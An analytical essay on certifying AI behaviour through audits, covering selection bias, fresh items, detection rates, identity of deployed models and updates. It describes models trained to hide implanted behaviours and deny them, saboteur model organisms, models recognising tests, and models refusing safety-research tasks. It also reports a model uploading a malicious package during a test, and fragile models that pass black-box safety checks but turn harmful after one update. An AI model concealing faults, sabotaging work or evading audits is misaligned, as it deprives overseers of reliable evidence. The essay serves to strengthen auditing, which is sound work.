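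Choosing among auditors also creates the selection problem that arises with model scores. Suppose five auditors each have a 10% chance of passing a model that should fail. If their errors are independent, a developer who hires all five and publishes only the best result has a 41% chance of getting at least one pass, even if nobody is corrupt. The result would be much less misleading if the developer had to disclose every audit it commissioned.

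SB 813 answers part of the objection. It lets a verification organisation charge market rates to the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. The state must also consider conflicts of interest when it decides whether to suspend or end an organisation's designation. According to Mondaq, AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work and from assigning anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the company within the past 12 months.

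These rules deal with bribery and divided loyalties better than with the pressure to win repeat business. An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on this year's result may still worry about losing next year's contract. Assigning auditors at random would remove that worry, but Scholl argues that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests.

That second claim seems too strong. A regulator could assign auditors at random and give more work to those whose tests had proved more reliable. Auditors would then compete for the regulator's approval instead of the developer's. It is hard to find out whose tests are reliable, because serious failures are rare and may appear years after an audit. A regulator could partly solve this by giving several auditors the same model with a planted fault and checking who finds it.

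California's scheme is also weaker than its supporters say. Joining is voluntary, and completing an audit doesn't protect developers from liability. SB 813 only makes the audit relevant evidence in a lawsuit. This gives developers less reason to look for a lenient auditor, but also less reason to hire any auditor.

### Tracing a faulty test afterwards

Even an honest and competent auditor can run a faulty test. In 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI reached real computer systems during security tests, and the evaluator Irregular traced its customers' publicly disclosed cases to one shared test scenario. A fault in one evaluator's software can therefore affect the results of several developers, who may not know they used the same setup.

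A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of every run. It would identify:

- the version of the testing software and its environment
- the network access that the model actually had
- the systems that the test was supposed to target
- the model and the safeguards in place
- whether the run shared any services with other customers' tests
- where the evaluator stored the evidence.

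The evaluator could then look up which past runs used a faulty configuration instead of trying to reconstruct them from memory and incomplete logs.

Behaviour suites need the same record, since an ordinary scoring fault can change a result without anyone noticing. Suppose a certificate requires 85% on a 200-item honesty suite and a model passes 182 items, or 91%. Six months later, the evaluator discovers that the scoring program automatically passed 20 of the items. The model passed 162 of the other 180, or 90%. But if it should have failed all 20, its true score was 81%, too low for the certificate.

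The evaluator can settle this by regrading the 20 answers, provided it kept them. If it kept only the total, it has to rerun the items on the same model with the same instructions and safeguards. The developer may have replaced that model by then, and a product name such as "Astra" can cover several versions. The record should therefore identify the exact version, and either the answers or the model should remain available for as long as anyone relies on the certificate.

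According to SC Media, contracts usually require evaluators to notify a customer only when something goes wrong in that customer's own test. The commentary recommends that evaluators also notify every other customer whose runs used the faulty setup. Customers should be able to ask the evaluator to check their past runs and report what it finds.

If a certificate relies on a score that turns out to be wrong, the evaluator should have to tell both the customer and the body that issued the certificate, which can then warn the buyers. The customer is often the developer, who has the least reason to pass on news that a good score was wrong.

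Current rules cover only part of this. According to Mondaq, AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, which would help if those documents include individual runs and answers. SB 813 lets the state consider poor documentation when it decides whether to end a designation, but does not require anyone to disclose a faulty test. Illinois requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A scoring error that gave an unsafe model a passing grade would not obviously count as such an incident.

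## What evidence an auditor needs before relying on a suite

Suppose a company wants a certificate that its chatbot is honest, and shows an auditor a score of 92% on its own 400-item honesty suite. Selection may have inflated the score, every item may involve a bribe, or customers may use a different version of the model. The auditor needs separate evidence to rule out each of these problems. The table lists seven kinds of evidence, and none of the current audit schemes described earlier requires all seven.

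| Evidence | Error it guards against | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Selection log | Treating a test as independent after the developer has selected on it | FDA recommendation for some medical software; an inference for AI models |
| Score on fresh items | Luck with particular items, and memorised answers | Established practice |
| Score on a held-out suite in another format | Suite-specific gain | Used in research; an inference for audits |
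| Measured detection rate | Passing a model because the test can't find the fault | Used in research; a published proposal for audits |
| Checks for refusal and evaluation awareness | Mistaking evasion or good behaviour under test for the target property | Used in research and by some developers; an inference for audits |
| Proof that the tested model is the deployed one | Certifying one model and selling another | Published proposal, partly piloted |
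| Rule for updates | Applying an old result to a changed model | Established for medical devices; a published proposal for frontier AI |

### The selection log

A selection log records every candidate that a developer scored on a suite, the feedback the developer received and the changes it kept. The log should include abandoned candidates, any use of the suite on earlier models, and whether the developer saw only total scores or read the failed answers, which reveal far more about the suite.

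The auditor needs the log mainly to confirm that the team did not use the fresh items or the held-out suite for selection. If the log shows that the team ran its "held-out" suite every month and acted on the results, the auditor should treat that suite as validation data.

The developer writes the log and could leave candidates out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for this kind of problem. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. For now, an auditor can interview staff separately and compare the log with records that are harder to alter, such as records of how the company allocated its computing power.

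### A worked audit with fresh items

The auditor writes 400 fresh items by the same procedure as the old ones, and the model scores 85% on them. The gap between the two scores is 7 points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{400} + \frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{400}} \approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 points. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 2.6 to 11.4 points, so the ordinary noise of drawing items is unlikely to explain it. The old score probably benefited from selection or from leaked items, unless the fresh items are harder.

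The auditor can use the log to choose between these explanations. If the developer picked the best of 150 equally good candidates with independent errors, the earlier formula predicts about 4.7 points of inflation, and a gap of 7 would be unremarkable. If the candidates' errors correlated at 0.8, the formula predicts only 2.1 points, and a gap of 7 or more would occur about 2% of the time. In that case, the auditor should look for leaked items, detailed feedback that steered the search, or candidates missing from the log.

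To check whether the fresh items are harder, the auditor can run the starting model, from before the selection began, on both sets. If it scores 78% on the old items and 77% on the fresh ones, difficulty explains about 1 of the 7 points. The 95% interval for the other 6 is roughly 0.7 to 11.3, assuming the two models' errors on the same items correlate at 0.5. The auditor can then be fairly confident that the old score is inflated, but can't say precisely by how much.

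The certificate should use the fresh score, which is 85% with an interval of about 81.5% to 88.5%. If the pass mark were 90%, the model would have passed on the developer's items but clearly failed on the auditor's.

Now suppose the model had also scored 92% on the fresh items. The interval for the gap would be about −3.8 to 3.8 points, so selection could still have added a few points. A suite-specific gain could be much larger without producing a gap, since a model that behaves honestly only when it recognises a bribe would do equally well on both sets.

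Finding no gap is even weaker evidence if the auditor makes the new items by rewording the old ones. In a test with planted contamination, *CleanScore* found that comparing original and reworded items missed a substantial share of the effect. A developer could also train on rewordings and pass such a check.

### A held-out suite in another format

To check whether a gain is specific to the developer's suite, the auditor needs an honesty test that doesn't resemble it. Suppose the auditor writes 400 sales conversations in which an honest answer would lose the sale. The starting model is honest in 70% of them and the final model in 73%. Under the same assumption about correlated errors, the 3-point gain has an interval of about −1.4 to 7.4 points. On the fresh bribery items, the gain was 8 points, with an interval of about 4 to 12.

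The auditor can therefore conclude that training made the model more honest when someone offers it a bribe. It is uncertain whether the model became more honest in sales, and a buyer who wants a sales assistant should give the 73% more weight than the 85%.

A single held-out suite can mislead an auditor. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the prompt-injection method selected on one benchmark did very well on one unseen benchmark and badly on another. The auditor should choose at least two formats before seeing any results and use a different grader from the developer's. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that auditors should be able to define the metrics and criteria instead of only validating the company's choices.

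### How often the audit catches a known fault

Even a new test in a new format is weak evidence if it rarely catches the fault. Suppose that 10% of candidate models are faulty and that sound models always pass. If the test has detection rate $d$, the probability that a passing model is faulty is

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-d)}{0.1\,(1-d)+0.9}$$

If a model has a 10% probability of being faulty before the test, a pass lowers that probability to 1.1% when the test detects 90% of faulty models, 5.3% when it detects 50%, and 8.2% when it detects 20%. A pass at the 20% detection rate should therefore hardly reassure a buyer.

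An auditor also needs a test's false alarm rate to interpret its detection rate, since a test that flags every model will catch every faulty one. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading audits by their independence and evidence, and recommends that auditors report both rates. If 10% of models are faulty, and a test catches 90% of those but also flags 20% of sound models, two-thirds of the models it flags will be sound.

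Measuring these rates requires testing the auditor on models whose condition is already known. Researchers make faulty models, called *model organisms*, by deliberately training in a fault. Many are needed to show that a detection rate is high. An auditor who catches all of 29 faulty models can claim, with 95% confidence, a detection rate of at least 90%. Catching three out of three supports a lower bound of only about 37% at the same confidence level. Both figures assume that the models are independent draws from the kind of faulty model the auditor will encounter.

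*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a small blind test of this kind at Anthropic. The team trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign models. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations per audit, and a human researcher then had two hours to review the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly.

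The automated auditor on its own exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always noted sabotage by the other two in its summaries of individual conversations, but averaging over thousands of conversations obscured those cases. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. An auditor who receives only a suite's average could miss a rare but serious fault for the same reason, so the developer should also provide the individual answers.

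### What AuditBench measured

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a public collection of 56 versions of one open model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Auditors can use it to practise finding implanted faults. One version flatters users, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. A second round of training taught the models not to admit the behaviour when asked.

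An investigating agent, built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version without knowing its hidden behaviour. It could then make ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them described that behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| With summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
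| With the best tool | 58.0% |
| Easiest group of models, average over tools | 51.3% |
| Hardest group of models, average over tools | 22.2% |

The best tool used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. Models were easiest to audit when they had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and hardest when they had learned it from example conversations, followed by training that penalised confessions. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

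If these success rates were detection rates, a model that passed would have a 6.7% chance of being faulty after ordinary conversation and a 4.5% chance with the best tool, given the same 10% starting point. But they only approximate detection rates. The experiment did not measure false alarms, because all 56 models had an implanted behaviour. Allowing ten guesses also made the task easier than a real audit, since a certifier would have little use for an auditor who listed ten suspicions about every model. However, the agent had to find an unknown fault, which is harder than testing for a named one such as sycophancy, and an agent using a stronger model would probably find more.

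Extra tools can also distract an investigator. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and many used their questions to pursue suspicions taken from the summaries. They were better than the default agent at finding models that defer to users' mistakes but worse at finding models with a strong concern for animal welfare. An auditor should therefore measure the detection rate of the whole procedure, including the people who read the results, rather than that of each tool.

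The auditor's independence can matter too. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* calculates that an outside firm using the same family of AI models as the company it audits would find and report, on average, 29% of the faults the company missed. For three of the four kinds of fault, the figure is about 9%. These numbers come from assumed rates, not observed audits, but an auditor could test the assumption by repeating the detection exercise with another developer's model.

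### Whether implanted faults resemble natural ones

Auditors need to detect faults that arise by accident in ordinary training, and these may be easier or harder to find than implanted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their implanted faults are easier to find, because narrow training on one behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of a model.

To test how much the training method matters, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven methods to train 61 small models with three harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes. Within each family, they adjusted the training so that the versions showed the quirk about equally often. Tools that examine a model's internal values still had very different success on different versions. The quirk was often harder to find when the researchers worked it into the model's original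 training data, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise. The size of the effect may not carry over to behaviour suites, because these models had only about a billion parameters and behaviour suites don't use such tools. But it is unsafe to generalise a detection rate from a single training method.

More realistic model organisms might help. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that several measures of realism correlate with how easily auditors' tools work on a model. It also warns that people could over-optimise those measures, which by Goodhart's law would make them less reliable for choosing model organisms to test a suite on.

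Some implanted faults may be too weak to count as a test of the suite. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its implanted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model did. Missing a fault that rarely appears is a different kind of failure from missing a common one, so the auditor should report how often each faulty model misbehaves.

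Anthropic's own audits missed a naturally occurring fault in 2026. During security tests that had mistakenly left internet access open, its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic says its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. When Anthropic later simulated the situation, the model took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs.

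The fault was therefore easy to trigger, but Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Measuring the detection rate with faults that appear in the audit's existing scenarios would not have revealed this gap. A more useful exercise would have one team implant faults without knowing which scenarios the auditors use.

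### Refusals and recognised tests

Suppose the honesty suite counts a refusal as a pass. The final model passed 340 of the 400 fresh items, but 60 of those passes were refusals, so it was honest in 280 of the 340 answers it gave, or 82%. If the starting model passed 308 items, including 10 refusals, it was honest in 298 of 390 answers, or 76%. The gain is then about 6 points on answered items instead of 8 on all items, and the final model has also become less useful. The auditor should report refusals separately and include harmless requests to see whether the model refuses those too.

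Refusals can also hide a fault. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused the research tasks. A refused task gives no evidence about whether the model would have sabotaged it. If a model attempts the task in all 300 runs and an auditor sees no sabotage, the true rate is probably below 1%. If the model refuses half of those runs, the auditor can only put the limit at about 2%.

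Evaluation awareness is harder to remove. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made its test environment more realistic, and models could no longer reliably tell real work from the same work done inside the test setup. But when asked, they could still tell alignment tests from ordinary use from the tasks themselves. This doesn't prove that models notice tests without being asked, or that they behave differently when they do. The auditor therefore needs the paired comparison described earlier, with and without signs of testing, and should vary the tasks as well as the setting.

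Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. In Anthropic's simulated version of the security incident, two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation. They might have behaved better in a real environment. But during the real incident, Mythos 5 had called its surroundings simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. An auditor can't assume that a model's belief about being tested is correct, or that it always improves the model's score.

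### The tested model and the deployed one

One product name can cover several versions of a model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that even a more specific identifier may not be enough to identify which configuration a safety claim was about.

Some resellers substitute a different model for the one they advertise. *KBF* (2026) tested 28 unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, and seven gave answers that were statistically inconsistent with the model they claimed to offer. A buyer who goes through a reseller may therefore not receive the certified model, though this doesn't show that developers swap their own models.

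Checking answers is an unreliable way to detect a swap. Suppose the certified model scores 85% on honesty, and a provider secretly sends a tenth of requests to a cheaper model that scores 60%. The combined score would be 82.5%. To have an 80% chance of noticing the difference, a tester would need about 3,400 items in the original audit and another 3,400 in the check. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that random substitution greatly weakens statistical checks, and that a provider can defeat checks that use known questions by recognising those questions. It describes secure hardware as the most robust solution.

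*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a system that runs the test on secure hardware, as the double-blind test of Google's model did. It also gives customers proof that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested, which the Google test didn't cover. Until a service offers such proof, an auditor can record the fingerprint of the tested weights and ask the company to declare in writing that it serves those weights with the same instructions and filters.

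### Why no test of answers can certify a future version

Developers often update a model after an audit, and customers may train it further on their own data. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that tests of a model's answers can't guarantee how it will behave after such training.

They start with a set of forbidden pairs, each made up of a question and an answer that the model must not give. A model is *aligned* if it never gives any of the forbidden answers. A developer then updates the model on a set of training examples with one step of gradient descent:

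$$\theta_{+} = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta; V)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $V$ for the training examples, $L$ for the model's error on them and $\alpha$ for the size of the training step. The model is *robustly aligned* for those examples if it is still aligned after the step, whatever the step size. Bakman and colleagues prove that an aligned model isn't necessarily robustly aligned, and that no *black-box* test, meaning one that uses only the model's answers to questions, can certify robust alignment, even with unlimited questions.

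As a simplified example, suppose the last part of a model multiplies its input by two weights, one after the other. In model A both weights are 1, and in model B they are 0.1 and 10. Both models return their input unchanged, so they give the same answer to every question. Now a developer trains each one on a single example, where the input is 1 and the correct answer is 2, with a step size of 0.1. The step changes each weight in proportion to the other. Afterwards, model A multiplies its input by 1.21 and model B by about 11.

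The proof does the same with tables of weights, or matrices. If the last part of the model computes $W_2W_1x$, then for any invertible matrix $A$

$$W_2W_1x = (W_2A)(A^{-1}W_1)x$$

so the model with the new matrices gives exactly the same answers. Its weights respond differently to training, though, and it is possible to choose $A$ so that one step on harmless examples makes the model give a chosen forbidden answer. A second theorem extends this to many forbidden answers at once, and the number can grow in proportion to the number of hidden units, the model's internal variables at that point.

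The formal proof approximates the model with a simpler network, treats the output as a number and measures error by squared differences. It assumes that the network has at least two hidden units and that the update changes only the last two layers. It also assumes that the model makes some error on the training examples and that those examples are related, in a precise geometric sense, to the forbidden question. Bakman and colleagues expect the result to extend to other measures of error.

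They also used a different method to build fragile language models, training each one to behave well at first but badly after one update. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, a fragile version of the 3-billion-parameter model Llama 3.2 responded safely 95% of the time. After one training step on 32 harmless examples, that fell to 9%, while the ordinary version stayed at 97%. The effect depended partly on the type of update. One step on school mathematics problems left the fragile model at 92%. With a much smaller step size, the method failed to produce a fragile model.

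These models were built to be fragile. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces such extreme fragility, and they leave open how often milder forms occur. The theorem shows that passing a black-box test can't rule out failure after an update, but it doesn't show that such failure is likely.

The result also leaves the auditor other options, such as examining the weights, restricting the kinds of update, or retesting the model after an update. Retesting is the simplest because the auditor then only has to judge the updated model as it is.

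### When an update should void the result

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. They suggest occasional deep reviews, further reviews after major changes or serious incidents, and automatic monitoring of parts that change quickly.

A sensible rule for a behaviour suite would suspend the certificate after any change to the weights until the new version passes on fresh items. A change to the product's instructions, filters or tools could require a smaller retest of the behaviours it might affect. The certificate shouldn't cover versions that customers have trained further, unless someone tests those too. These details are inferences, but they resemble the plans that medical-device makers already agree with the FDA. The error budgets described earlier could limit mistaken approvals over a series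 of updates.

### Narrower claims when evidence is missing

An auditor who lacks some of this evidence can still issue a certificate, as long as it claims less.

| Missing evidence | What the certificate can still say |
|---|---|
| Selection log | The model scored 85% on the auditor's new items; the developer's own score carries no weight |
| Fresh items | The model scored 92% on a suite that its developer may have used to select it |
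| Held-out suite | The model was honest in 85% of conversations involving a bribe |
| Detection rate | The auditor looked for the fault and didn't find it, with an unknown chance of missing it |
| Refusal and awareness checks | The model gave answers that the suite accepts, under test conditions |
| Proof of identity | The result applies to the weights the auditor received |
| Update rule | The result was correct on the date of the test |

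*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for certifying AI research agents, allows verdicts of "inconclusive" and "not evaluated" as well as "pass" and "refuted", which is useful in such cases. In the worked audit, a pass mark of 83% would give an inconclusive result because it falls within the interval of 81.5% to 88.5%. The auditor could then test more items, provided the plan for doing so was fixed in advance.

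Several narrow claims don't automatically support a broad one. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that even correct pieces of research can produce overconfident safety assessments when people combine them wrongly. Suppose 10% of models are faulty, as before, and two tests each catch half of them. If the tests miss faults independently, a model that passes both has a 2.7% chance of being faulty. If they miss the same faults, perhaps because they share a grader, the chance is 5.3%. The auditor can measure how much the misses overlap by running both tests on the same known faulty models.

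### The developer's case on cost and confidentiality

Developers can fairly object that this is a lot of work. If each item takes half an hour to write and check, one person would need ten weeks to produce the 400 bribery items and 400 sales conversations. SecureBio had four days to test a model before its release. Halving the fresh set to 200 items would save two and a half weeks, but it would widen the interval around 85% from about 3.5 points on each side to almost 5.

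Auditors can reduce the work each audit requires by preparing items before a release and sharing a collection of faulty models with other auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues have published such a collection, but auditors who tune their methods on a public collection will eventually overstate their detection rates. A shared collection would therefore need a hidden part used only to measure auditors' performance.

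The selection log raises a more serious concern, because a list of every training change would show a competitor what worked. However, the auditor could count the candidates and estimate how closely their errors correlate from a log that identifies candidates by code number and records their results on each item, the feedback the team received and the final choice. The auditor could ask for a description of a particular change if the results looked odd.

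Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material at the company's offices, under strict confidentiality agreements. The company's board would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted version. Companies already accept similar terms with financial auditors and with firms that test their computer security. After the 2026 security incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to its records for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and to let employees share confidential information. METR was investigating known incidents, so the agreement doesn't show that developers would accept the same access for routine certificates.

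A long log shouldn't count against a company by itself, because teams that worry it will look bad have a reason to test less or to leave candidates out. If the fresh and held-out scores are good, the auditor has direct evidence about the final model, however many candidates the company tried.
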